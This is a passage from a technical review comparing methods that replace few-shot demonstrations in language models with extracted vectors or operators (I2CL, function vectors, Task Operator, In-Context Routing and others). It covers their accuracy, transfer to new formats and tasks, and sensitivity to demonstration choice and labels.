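I2CL recovered 93% of the few-shot gain in its own paper but only 22% in Woo and colleagues' test of Llama 3.2 3B. The choice of tasks partly explains the difference. On the seven tasks Woo and colleagues added, demonstrations slightly lower the model's average accuracy, from 78.2% to 77.8%, so there is no average gain for I2CL to reproduce. I2CL lowers it further, to 73.6%.

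The five tasks that both papers use allow a closer comparison. The averages below come from the papers' scores on those tasks.

| Model | Tested by | Query alone | I2CL | Few-shot | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Li and colleagues | 60.8% | 75.7% | 78.5% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | Li and colleagues | 56.5% | 74.2% | 77.6% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Woo and colleagues | 66.9% | 75.9% | 79.8% | 70% |
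| Mistral 7B | Woo and colleagues | 70.2% | 77.0% | 80.5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | Woo and colleagues | 66.1% | 68.9% | 74.1% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Woo and colleagues | 76.9% | 78.8% | 84.8% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Woo and colleagues | 73.9% | 74.2% | 80.1% | 6% |

I2CL's score did not fall in most of the newer models, and it lies between 74 and 79% in all of them except the very small Qwen model. Zero-shot scores rose much more, which left I2CL less room to improve on them. Few-shot prompting still improved the newer models by 6 to 13 points, so a ceiling on these tasks does not fully explain the smaller shares.

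The papers' scores show that the tasks changed and that the models became better without examples, but not why I2CL adds so little to a strong model. At least four of Woo and colleagues' five models had extra training to follow instructions, which may make them less responsive to I2CL's changes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction-tuned Mistral model still gained a good deal.

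The way I2CL was tuned is another possible cause of its low scores. Li and colleagues chose one set of calibration settings for all tasks, and I2CL has no held-out check to turn it off where it lowers accuracy. In Llama 3.2 3B, it scored below the model given only the query on nine of the twelve tasks. Attention-Patching uses held-out examples to set its strength, which can be close to zero. Adding the same check to I2CL, and testing it on the same model before and after instruction tuning, would help separate these explanations.

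### Fine-tuning and prompt compression

When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same few examples, accuracy averaged 73.2% with LoRA and 73.0% with IA3, which trains scaling factors for the model's activations. I2CL's average was only slightly higher, at 75.1%. LoRA's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points on EmoC. Excluding the Subj dataset, IA3 averages 75.0% and I2CL 75.3%. IA3 trains 262,000 parameters, compared with 128 for I2CL, but uses no vectors from the demonstrations. Its similar accuracy suggests that learned rescaling can account for much of what I2CL achieves.

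Prompt tuning, which trains an artificial token in every layer, was less accurate than prompting with the query alone. Li and colleagues tried using more of these tokens, but the method then overfitted the few examples.

Woo and colleagues also report higher average accuracy for Attention-Patching than for LoRA in all five models. The gap ranges from 0.4 points in Gemma 2 27B, where LoRA reached 86.9%, to 7.6 points in Qwen3.5 0.8B, where LoRA reached 62.8%. They found that Attention-Patching also scored higher when both methods had only five examples per class for fitting, although it still had its demonstrations and the held-out examples used to choose its strength.

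Woo and colleagues' LoRA runs were very short. With 25 examples per class, batches of four and a single pass through the data, a two-class task gets about 13 updates, whereas Li and colleagues ran LoRA for 100 passes. On claim checking, Llama 3.2 3B scored 73.0% with Woo and colleagues' LoRA and 79.2% without LoRA training. The comparison therefore favours Attention-Patching when there is little training, but gives little evidence of what well-tuned fine-tuning could achieve. Kwon and colleagues found that LoRA overtook their linear map once more demonstrations were available, which is another reason not to assume that a regression will beat gradient descent.

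Some methods shorten the demonstrations instead of replacing them. One of these keeps only the cached formatting and label words, and it averaged 68.3% accuracy on Li and colleagues' nine tasks, higher than task vectors and ICVs but lower than I2CL.

The three trained compressors, AutoCompressors, ICAE and CEPE, averaged about 64 to 65%, but their results varied greatly between tasks. AutoCompressors scored 92.4% on two-way film-review sentiment, above I2CL's 87.7%, but only 29.6% on EmoC, where prompting with the query alone scored 41.8%. Li and colleagues did not adapt the published compressors to the tasks, and they acknowledge that the compressors are meant for much longer texts, so the low averages are not good evidence against compression in general.

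### Words, lists and reasoning

*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, published in October 2026, tests tasks on which the model has to produce the answer itself, rather than choose from a short list of labels as in classification. It uses two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models and eight tasks: two with single words, three with lists of letters and three with reasoning problems. Every extraction method received the same eight demonstrations and 32 further inputs without answers.

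| Task, Qwen3 8B | Query alone | Task vector | Function vector | Task Operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Singular to plural | 0.0% | 64.8% | 53.9% | 75.0% | 82.8% |
| Uppercase a list | 0.0% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reverse a list | 0.0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Remove repeated letters | 0.0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
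| GSM8K (school maths) | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% | 90.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 19.0% | 26.0% | 22.4% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 21.2% | 22.7% | 19.7% | 33.3% | 34.9% |

A task vector is nearly sufficient for capitalizing letters, because one rule applies to every letter, but it fails when the answer depends on the order of the list. Llama 3.1 8B follows the same pattern on reversal, where its accuracy is 6.3% with the task vector, 51.6% with Task Operator and 48.4% with the demonstrations.

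Making the change to the hidden state depend on the query is not enough by itself. Conceptors do this by transforming the hidden state with a stored matrix, but they scored only 4.7% in Qwen3 8B on both reversal and removing repeated letters.

The word and list tasks have only 128 test examples each, so Task Operator's 7-point deficit on reversal in Qwen3 8B amounts to nine lists. The choice of demonstrations adds uncertainty. Over ten random sets of demonstrations, Task Operator averaged 63.9% at removing repeated letters in Qwen3 8B, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points, and the function vector averaged 55.8%. In Qwen3 4B the averages were 26.9% and 16.6%, whereas the main comparison reports 17.2% and 16.4%. Task Operator's advantage over function vectors on this task is therefore fairly well supported, though its exact size is uncertain.

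The zero-shot scores of 0% come from word and list tasks whose prompts, like "cheese =>", don't indicate the task. The comparison doesn't include a prompt with an instruction such as "Translate into French", which would take only a few tokens. The scores measure how much of the demonstrations' effect each method recovers, but they don't show that a user would need demonstrations or a vector for a task that is easy to describe.

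The same paper compares Task Operator, with its data unchanged, with Adaptive Task Vectors and In-Context Routing trained on 8, 32 or 128 examples.

| Task and model | Adaptive Task Vectors (8 / 32 / 128) | In-Context Routing (8 / 32 / 128) | Task Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, Qwen3 4B | 3.1% / 15.6% / 26.6% | 10.2% / 6.2% / 13.3% | 17.2% |
| Repeated letters, Qwen3 8B | 56.2% / 42.2% / 60.9% | 32.0% / 42.2% / 42.2% | 65.6% |
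| English to French, Qwen3 8B | 50.8% / 60.2% / 64.8% | 2.3% / 4.7% / 5.5% | 67.2% |

The generated vectors come close to Task Operator's accuracy in the larger model and exceed it once in the smaller one, but they need 16 times as many labelled examples. Routing does far better at removing repeated letters than at translation. This fits the fact that routing can use only the query's own tokens, which include the letters of the answer but not the French translation.

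### Longer answers

A method that works for one token may fail over a whole paragraph, because each generated token becomes part of the input for the next. Woo and colleagues tested this on school maths, translation, news summaries and CommonGen, where the model writes a sentence containing given words. Attention-Patching used 32 examples for calibration, and LoRA used the same number for training. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B, with those for the vector methods and few-shot prompting averaged over demonstration contexts of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. COMET is an automatic measure of translation quality, and ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording follows a reference text.

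| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Korean translation (COMET) | News summaries (ROUGE-L) | CommonGen (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 51.4% | 47.3 | 16.8 | 45.8 |
| ICV | 52.3% | 46.5 | 16.9 | 46.1 |
| Linear Task Vector | 41.5% | 45.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| LoRA | 56.1% | 62.7 | 18.1 | 48.2 |
| SITE | 69.4% | 57.1 | 16.9 | 49.2 |
| Attention-Patching | 70.3% | 76.5 | 22.8 | 55.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 70.3% | 79.1 | 24.9 | 56.6 |

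The Linear Task Vector improves this model's classification but more than halves its score on CommonGen. Its matrix changes the final state just before the model chooses each token, so the drop may come from small errors that accumulate as the sentence grows. This suggests that good classification scores don't reliably predict how well a method will do on longer text.

SITE matches few-shot prompting on maths but recovers less than a third of the gain from demonstrations on Korean translation. Attention-Patching recovers most of the gain on all four tasks. On Spanish translation, demonstrations raise the COMET score only from 83.2 to 85.2, and Attention-Patching reaches 84.6.

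Attention-Patching does less well on maths in some other models. In Gemma 2 27B, it raises GSM8K accuracy from 79.8% to an average of 83.5%, while demonstrations raise it to 88.0%. In Qwen3.5 0.8B, it falls further behind with the longest context, scoring 20.1% against 31.5% for few-shot prompting. In Gemma 2 2B, however, Attention-Patching raises accuracy from 55.2% to 57%, while demonstrations reduce it to about 47%.

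*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* also reports large gains on GSM8K, but part of them may come from answer format. An answer counts only if it follows the words "The answer is" within the first 512 tokens. The demonstrations use that phrase, while the zero-shot prompt only tells the model to think step by step, so a model given that prompt can solve the problem and still be marked wrong.

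| Model | Query alone | Task vector | Function vector | Task Operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.2% | 59.1% | 62.6% | 67.8% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% | 41.3% | 41.7% | 75.8% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.5% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 86.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% | 90.8% |

In both families, the larger model scores much lower than the smaller one without demonstrations but higher with them. The 8B models are unlikely to be worse at school maths, so they probably lose many points by wording their answers differently or running out of tokens. Task Operator would then be restoring the expected ending and length, as well as possibly improving reasoning. That is still useful to someone who needs answers in a fixed format, but a score that accepted any correct final number would measure mathematical ability better.

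### Retests by other groups

Several groups have retested the methods from 2023 and 2024. Researchers proposing a competing method ran most of these retests, and they had less reason to tune the older methods carefully. Results that recur across groups are therefore more informative than any single ranking.

There is good evidence that ICVs are a poor substitute for demonstrations when the task has a precise answer. Li and colleagues found a modest gain on classification, and Woo and colleagues found almost none in four of the five models they tested. On the word tasks, *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* reports that ICVs scored close to zero-shot in all four models, even with the vector's strength tuned for each task. In a comparison of existing methods, Brumley and colleagues also found that function vectors beat ICVs on word-level tasks.

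Whether task vectors or function vectors are more accurate is less settled. On eight classification benchmarks, Kwon and colleagues measured 68.9% for task vectors and 58.9% for function vectors in Qwen2.5 7B, and 75.5% and 71.3% in Qwen3 8B. Woo and colleagues also found task vectors more accurate in their Qwen model, but function vectors more accurate in Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 27B. In Qwen3 8B, the order reverses on the eight word, list and reasoning tasks, where function vectors average 46.6% and task vectors 43.7%, mainly because function vectors are much better at removing repeated letters.

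Attention-Patching and Task Operator appeared within weeks of each other, and neither paper tests the other's method. Both report results on GSM8K with Llama 3.2 3B, where Attention-Patching recovers all of the few-shot gain and Task Operator recovers about 81% of it. However, the papers' scoring rules and zero-shot baselines differ too much to tell from these figures which method is more accurate.

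## Transfer to new formats, domains and tasks

In the comparisons so far, the queries came from the same data set and used the same prompt format as the demonstrations. Papers call a test out of distribution (OOD) when the two differ in some way, which can range from a fresh set of demonstrations to a new task. The few-shot baseline also varies across these tests, and a method can look strong merely because the baseline had to use the wrong examples.

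| What is new | Example | Demonstrations in the few-shot baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Other labelled reviews from the same data set | The new demonstrations |
| Format or language | English word pairs, then multiple choice | No baseline for the change of format |
| Data set | One collection of film reviews, then another | None, or the new data set's own |
| Task | News topics, then cause and effect | Only demonstrations of other tasks |

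### New demonstrations of the same task

Li and colleagues found that I2CL's fitted coefficients still work when new demonstrations replace the old ones. Only the coefficients carry over, and the context vectors come from the new demonstrations, so this result is little evidence that a stored vector works outside the conditions it came from.

*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* compares an operator extracted from eight demonstrations with one extracted from eight different demonstrations, using the same 32 queries. Across four models and three tasks, the correlation between the two operators' scaling factors $w$ was 0.96 to 0.99. The average cosine similarity of their retrieved values $b$ was 0.94 to 0.95 for reversing a list but only 0.81 to 0.84 for translation.

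The correlation of the scaling factors is less impressive than it looks because, like the stability figures for different queries, it counts every site equally, and it is high whenever the same heads attend strongly to the demonstrations in both cases. The answers still depend on the choice of demonstrations, as the spread in Task Operator's accuracy at removing repeated letters showed.

### The same task in another format

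Todd and colleagues extracted an English-French vector from word pairs, and it also worked in an unfinished English sentence about the word "daily". Such results encouraged the view that a function vector represents the task itself, regardless of the prompt's format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this view with larger changes of format.

They used seven tasks: antonyms, synonyms, translation, past tenses, plurals, naming a word's category, and naming an effect of a cause. Each task came as a list of English word pairs, a list of pairs in French or Spanish, and a multiple-choice question that mixed the right answer with three others drawn at random from the same task's data. They ran 50 prompts for each task and format, 1,050 in total, through two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

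Function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice prompts for the same task. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. So a function vector's direction depended much more on the format than on the task.

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose output depends on the task and not on the format. For each head they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 pairs in all. They compared this matrix $R_{\ell j}$ with a matrix $D$ that has a 1 where two prompts share a task and a 0 elsewhere:

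$$\text{score}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho\big(R_{\ell j},\,D\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, computed over the pairs. A head scores highly if its output for an English antonym prompt resembles its output for a multiple-choice antonym prompt more than it resembles its output for an English plural prompt. A concept vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs. A function vector is built the same way, except that its heads are selected by their effect on the answer.

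The two rankings share none of their top five heads in any of the four models, and at most four of their top 20. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 of each ranking have 28 heads in common, compared with about 10 expected by chance among the model's 1,024.

Opiełka and colleagues also patched outputs from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones, to check whether the causal test had missed the concept-vector heads because it patched outputs only between prompts of the same format. They found the same function-vector heads again. These heads evidently carry the task in both formats, but they write it into the residual stream in different directions.

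### Steering with function and concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues compared the vectors' effects on prompts with conflicting demonstrations. Each prompt gave three examples of one task, then two of English-to-French translation, then the query. Models usually translated the query. The researchers added a vector for the first task at the last token and measured how much the probability of that task's answer rose. In one antonym prompt with the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the first token of the French "salé" and 2% to "sweet".

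| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 points |

The pieces "su" and "dou" probably begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The French function vector therefore encoded both the correct relation and the language of its demonstrations. The multiple-choice vector mostly encoded the punctuation of an answer such as "(b)".

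More broadly, function vectors again raised the right answer's probability most when the formats matched, and often lost much of their effect when the formats differed. Concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of the French translation almost as much as those from French prompts. This suggests that the vectors carry a general signal for a foreign language.

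Concept vectors had almost no effect in a zero-shot prompt, which makes them poor substitutes for demonstrations. They could strengthen a task that the prompt already demonstrated but could not introduce one. If the prompt is only "salty →", the vector has to supply the relation, the output language and the form of the answer, and a concept vector leaves out much of this by design. A function vector's dependence on format makes it harder to reuse, but demonstrations also supply format information.

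It is unclear how the two groups of heads are related. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads may recognise the task and function-vector heads carry it out, which would resemble the detection and execution features that Kharlapenko and colleagues found. Alternatively, the concept-vector heads could be a backup. The two groups lie in similar layers, and patching the concept-vector heads had no clear effect, so the evidence does not strongly favour either account.

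The steering test has no ordinary few-shot baseline for a change of format. A natural baseline would put multiple-choice demonstrations before an open-ended query. The model might also answer that prompt with a bracket, which would mean the function vector faithfully reproduces the effect of its demonstrations.

Other evidence on formats is more limited. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* tests three templates: "Input" and "Output" fields, "Q" and "A" fields, and a plain arrow. On translation, Task Operator stayed close to few-shot accuracy with all three, while the task vector's accuracy depended more on the template. However, the researchers extracted a new operator for each template, so the test shows that the method works with several formats but doesn't show that one operator transfers between them. Direct transfer would be awkward because an operator for "Input"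 and "Output" has no values for an arrow.

I2CL also depends on the template. When Li and colleagues removed words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:" from the demonstrations before extracting the context vectors, accuracy fell noticeably.

### A new data set for a similar task

Li and colleagues also moved I2CL's context vectors and coefficients together from one classification data set to another, without using any examples from the second. SST-2 and MR are both sets of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and vectors from each improved accuracy on the other compared with zero-shot prompting. Vectors from SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment, improved accuracy on both.

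For other pairs, transfer could lower accuracy below the zero-shot level. Success in one direction also did not imply success in the other, for instance between SST-2 and a hate-speech data set. This asymmetry is not surprising, because the vectors and coefficients have to suit the target's labels and wording, and the target's zero-shot accuracy limits how much accuracy can improve.

The successful transfers are between similar datasets. SST-2 and MR both consist of reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, and Li and colleagues gave them the same template and the same two labels. SST-5 has a slightly different template, but its five labels include "positive" and "negative". These results show that I2CL's vectors can work on more than one sample of reviews, but they are weak evidence of transfer to a new domain, such as from film reviews to product reviews.

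Li and colleagues then used old vectors to help with a new task for which some labelled examples exist. The procedure relies on the finding that the fitted coefficients of similar tasks are similar:

1. Calibrate I2CL on the new task's demonstrations as usual, which gives coefficients $c_{\text{new}}$.
2. Keep every earlier task $i$ whose coefficients $c_i$ have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with $c_{\text{new}}$.
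3. Average the context vectors and coefficients of these tasks, with weights

$$P(i)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(c_{\text{new}},c_i)/0.5\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(c_{\text{new}},c_j)/0.5\big)}$$

4. Use the averages as the new context vectors and starting coefficients, and calibrate again on the new task's demonstrations.

The weights differ little because all the similarities are between 0.8 and 1. With two earlier tasks, the most uneven split is about 60 to 40. The final context vectors contain nothing from the new task's demonstrations, which influence the result only through calibration.

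Only SST-5 and MR had more than one similar task. Accuracy on SST-5 rose from 39.1% to 43.2%, above few-shot prompting's 41.7%. Accuracy on MR rose from 87.7% to 90.0%, still below few-shot prompting's 93.2%. The few-shot prompts contained only the target task's own demonstrations, while this version of I2CL also used labelled examples from related tasks. It also had a second round of calibration, and Li and colleagues did not test a second round without the old vectors. Standard deviations between runs were 2 to 4 points, so the gain on MR in particular could be partly due to chance.

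### Tasks with no examples of their own

Li, Li and colleagues developed In-Context Routing for use on new tasks and ran the largest test of such transfer. They trained the router on AGNews (news topics), SST-2 (sentiment), TREC (question types), CSQA (commonsense questions) and PIQA (physical reasoning), then tested it on these five data sets and seven others.

Three of the seven datasets are classed as near out-of-distribution (OOD): SST-5, MR and MRPC (paraphrases). The other four are classed as far OOD: CB (whether a statement follows from a text), COPA (causes and effects), CREAK (whether a claim is true) and AI2SciE (school science). Each test used up to 500 examples and three random seeds.

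On the five training sets, few-shot prompts contained five demonstrations per class from the same data set. Routing's average accuracy was within about a point of this baseline in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B but 8 points below it in Llama 2 7B. On the other seven sets, the few-shot prompt contained three-shot demonstrations from each training set and none from the tested task. The table gives percent accuracy for the query alone, this multi-task prompt, and routing, in that order.

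| Data set | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 25.8 / 37.4 / 38.6 | 27.6 / 42.2 / 36.6 | 31.4 / 37.2 / 41.4 |
| MR | 72.2 / 98.6 / 79.8 | 82.2 / 91.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 70.2 / 89.4 |
| MRPC | 44.4 / 68.2 / 53.4 | 68.8 / 72.4 / 69.4 | 72.4 / 76.2 / 73.2 |
| CB | 37.5 / 41.1 / 46.4 | 41.1 / 51.4 / 42.9 | 83.9 / 83.9 / 84.6 |
| COPA | 63.0 / 82.0 / 68.0 | 65.0 / 63.0 / 67.0 | 92.0 / 95.0 / 95.0 |
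| CREAK | 51.8 / 50.8 / 56.4 | 53.6 / 50.8 / 54.6 | 77.8 / 59.7 / 79.2 |
| AI2SciE | 34.8 / 45.4 / 37.2 | 78.4 / 89.6 / 82.6 | 90.4 / 95.8 / 93.2 |

Routing improved on zero-shot prompting in all 21 cases, though sometimes by very little. CB's public validation set has only 56 examples, so a rise from 41.1% to 42.9% would be one more correct answer. Multi-task few-shot prompting was less reliable, falling below zero-shot prompting in four cases, but it beat routing in 11 of the 21, lost in nine and tied in one.

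Three of its four failures were on CREAK, the only one of the seven sets whose labels, "yes" and "no", do not appear in the demonstrations. MR has the same labels as SST-2, SST-5 shares two of its five labels with SST-2, and the other four sets use letters, as CSQA and PIQA do. Demonstrations of other tasks may therefore help largely by showing the form of the answer. Few-shot prompting with demonstrations from CREAK itself improved accuracy in Woo and colleagues' tests, for example from 79.2% to 86.0% for Llama 3.2 3B.

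### Vector baselines on unseen tasks

Li, Li and colleagues also report average results across the seven unseen data sets for the vector methods I2CL, LIVE and M2IV. M2IV trains separate vectors for the attention and MLP outputs of every layer.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Results below zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 47.1% | 59.5% | 73.2% | |
| I2CL | 47.3% | 55.4% | 73.5% | 11 of 21 |
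| LIVE | 49.3% | 56.7% | 72.5% | 10 of 21 |
| M2IV | 49.6% | 57.9% | 72.9% | 8 of 21 |
| LoRA | not tested | 61.0% | 77.7% | 4 of 14 |
| In-Context Routing | 54.3% | 62.4% | 79.4% | 0 of 21 |
| Multi-task few-shot | 60.5% | 65.9% | 74.0% | 4 of 21 |

The paper does not explain how the three methods got a vector for a task that has no examples. One passage calls vector methods "not directly applicable" to these data sets and says the comparison there includes only zero-shot and few-shot prompting. The vectors might come from all five training sets together or from a single related one, and these would be very different tests.

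The I2CL vectors in this comparison almost certainly did not come from the target tasks. I2CL scored 71.6% on MR with Llama 2 7B here, but 87.7% when Li and colleagues tested the same model using MR demonstrations. Better vectors also seem to have been available. SST-2 is one of the five training sets, and Li and colleagues found that its vectors improve accuracy on MR, yet the I2CL baseline here did slightly worse on MR than the query alone. The comparison therefore shows that an unsuitable vector often lowers accuracy, but not how well I2CL would do with a sensibly chosen one.

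### What routing carries over

In Qwen2.5 7B, two sentiment analysis datasets, SST-5 and MR, account for 80% of routing's total gain over zero-shot on the seven sets. The router's training data included SST-2, which closely resembles MR. On the four far OOD sets, routing gained an average of 5.2 points in Llama 2 7B and about 2 points in each of the newer models.

Ordinary fine-tuning transferred too. Li, Li and colleagues trained LoRA on far fewer examples from the same five data sets, about as many as a few-shot prompt contains. It achieved nearly three-quarters of routing's average gain in Qwen2.5 7B and about half in Llama 3.1 8B. On MR in the Qwen model, it scored 88.5%, against 89.4% for routing. Some of the transfer must therefore come from training on several labelled tasks, whatever the method. However, LoRA scored below the zero-shot baseline on CB and CREAK in both models.

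The extracted attention directions do seem to contribute something of their own. In Llama 2 7B, random directions gave almost no gain on the unseen data sets:

| Directions | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| No routing | 47.5% | 46.8% |
| Eight random | 48.1% | 46.7% |
| Four extracted | 57.5% | 45.6% |
| Eight extracted | 57.3% | 52.0% |
| Twelve extracted | 54.4% | 43.4% |

This is the best evidence that few-shot prompts on different tasks share attention patterns that a method can reuse. But the far OOD gain appears only with eight directions, and it disappears when the router acts on the middle third of the layers (37.3% accuracy) or when training omits the penalty on large gates. If the settings were chosen using these far OOD results, the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

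The mix of training tasks also matters. With only AGNews, SST-2 and TREC, far OOD accuracy was 45.4%, slightly below zero-shot. Adding CSQA and PIQA to both extraction and training raised it to 52.0%, with COPA rising from 57% to 68%. In both COPA and PIQA, the model chooses between options A and B, so the shared format may explain part of the improvement. It can't explain all of the results, because accuracy also rose on CREAK but fell from 60.4% to 53.4% on MRPC, another A-or-B task.

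Li, Li and colleagues go further and interpret routing as capturing a general pattern of in-context learning. They note that it consistently raises the probability of words such as "illustrated" and "connections", which they associate with reasoning. But the same list contains "court", "acres" and "pipe", so the association is hard to take as strong evidence. The scoring also considers only each task's permitted labels, so raising the probability of "illustrated" cannot change the answer.

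Restricting the answers to these labels makes the test easier than replacing a few-shot prompt for translation. The query also often contains the options, which give the model a good clue to the task without examples. This helps routing, which can only redirect attention within the query.

### Whether a task vector should transfer

*Train Once, Reuse Everywhere* presents it as a limit on generality that vector methods depend on a task's own demonstrations. This is a real drawback, but a task vector can work as intended and still fail on a different task. A vector extracted from English-French pairs should produce French, so adding it to a question about causes and effects should not help. Demonstrations of the wrong task can be just as harmful, as the results on CREAK show.

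We can reasonably expect more of a vector when the task stays the same. A sentiment vector should work on reviews from another website, and if it fails there, that would suggest it had stored details of the original reviews. Transfer to a new format is harder to judge. If the new prompt specifies the form of the answer, a good vector would supply only the task, but if the prompt is a bare query, the vector has to supply both the task and the form.

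If a user has a few labelled examples of the new task, extracting a new vector is usually safer than reusing an old one. ELICIT (2024) stores a library of task vectors and retrieves a suitable one for each query, but it can only help with tasks that resemble something in the library.

A user with no labelled examples can still describe the task in words. Li, Li and colleagues' zero-shot prompts contain the query and a short template such as "Claim: … Label:", but no instruction to judge whether the claim is true. Their comparison therefore does not show whether a one-sentence instruction would help as much as routing.

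## Response to the demonstrations and side effects on the model

Two methods with the same average accuracy can respond quite differently when the examples are badly chosen or mislabelled, or when there are hundreds of them. A vector may also change behaviour unrelated to the task. Some of these differences matter in practice, and some help show what information from the examples is captured in a vector.

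### Badly chosen demonstrations

Few-shot accuracy depends on which examples go into the prompt and in what order. To test whether I2CL has the same weakness, Li and colleagues drew 20 random sets of demonstrations and used held-out data to find the one that worked worst for few-shot prompting. On the test data, this set lowered few-shot accuracy by about 7 points and I2CL's by about 0.5. They attribute this to context vectors keeping features of the task and losing surface details. In a two-dimensional plot, vectors from different sets of demonstrations do cluster by task.

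The test favours I2CL, because the researchers picked a set of demonstrations that worked badly for few-shot prompting. That set may not be bad for I2CL, so a fairer comparison would also look for I2CL's own worst set. The main results, from five random seeds that presumably also change the demonstrations, are more mixed. Averaged over tasks, I2CL's standard deviation was higher than few-shot prompting's in Llama 2 7B (3.0 points against 2.6) and GPT-J (4.5 against 3.3), but lower in GPT-2 XL (3.8 against 6.7) and Llama 3 8B (2.2 against 3.8). Some of I2CL's spread may come from the random noise in calibration.

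Methods that copy the demonstrations' effect have no separate training signal to correct for a poor set of them. In its main comparison, Task Operator scored 33.3% on graduate science questions in both Qwen3 models, but over five random sets of demonstrations it averaged 29.1% in the 4B model and 29.5% in the 8B model.

### Random labels

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of giving each input a random label at each of I2CL's two stages separately. Random labels barely affected accuracy during extraction but made the method fail during calibration. Shuffling the words within each demonstration during extraction clearly lowered accuracy.

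Averaging can explain why the context vector tolerates wrong labels. Suppose the activation recorded for example $i$ is roughly the sum of a part $f(x_i)$ from the text and a part $g(y_i)$ from the label. The context vector is then

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f(x_i)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g(y_i)$$

Swapping labels between examples only reorders the second sum. Drawing labels at random also changes how often each label occurs, but usually only slightly. The average would change only if the activation depended on the combination of text and label, and apparently little of that dependence remains. When Li and colleagues averaged each class on its own, the vectors were well separated in most tasks, so the label information is present until the classes are pooled.

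The context vector can therefore convey the kind of text, the format and the possible labels, but very little about which label belongs to which text. That mapping has to come from calibration or from what the model already knows.

### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Researchers studying few-shot prompting make a similar distinction. Task recognition means working out the set of possible answers, and task learning means working out which inputs go with which answers. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, traced the two to different attention heads.

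Their method measures how each head's output affects the labels' scores. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of the token's output vector and the final hidden state. A head's recognition score is the length of its output's projection onto the space spanned by the labels' output vectors. Its learning score measures how far that projection points from the wrong labels towards the right one.

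Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "positive" and (0, 1, 0) for "negative", and the right answer is "positive". A head that outputs (3, 3, 1) raises both labels equally, so it has a high recognition score and a learning score of zero. A head that outputs (1, −1, 4) writes little into the label space, but all of that favours the right answer, so its recognition score is low and its learning score is as high as possible.

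The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, eight demonstrations and seven classification data sets. Disabling the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 points, but most answers were still valid labels.

The researchers then removed one kind of information from the prompt at a time. When they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, disabling the learning heads made almost no further difference, while disabling the recognition heads still greatly hurt performance. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", disabling the recognition heads had little effect. This second result is a little puzzling because largely the same recognition heads ranked highest on data sets with different labels, so one might expect them to handle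 "0" and "1" as well.

Yang, Cho and Inoue also summed the outputs of each group of heads into a vector and injected it into zero-shot prompts. On classification, vectors from recognition heads raised accuracy to about the few-shot level, while vectors from learning heads helped less. The model could presumably already distinguish good reviews from bad ones and needed only the right label words. When the task was to write a short positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of answers, a judge model gave the highest ratings to text produced with the learning-head vectors. This task did not require a new mapping either, since the model could already write a positive review.

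I2CL can label random strings, special characters and numbers, even though the model could not have known the labels. This is a weak counterexample because I2CL trains on the labels during calibration, the same stage that random labels ruin. The classes look very different from each other, so the training only has to attach new names to distinctions the model already makes. Testing a purely extracted vector, such as a function vector, on the same data would show whether extraction alone can capture the new names.

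Results on reasoning tasks hint at something similar. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* applied an operator extracted from GSM8K's school maths to the competition problems of MATH-500. In Qwen3 4B, it scored 51.2%, the same as an operator extracted from MATH-500 itself. In Qwen3 8B, it scored 41.8%, against 50.6% for MATH-500's own operator and 19.0% for the query alone. Both data sets use step-by-step solutions that end in "The answer is", so this way of answering may be much of what the operator carries. On multiple-choice science questions, the GSM8K operator scored close to zero-shot in the two Qwen models.

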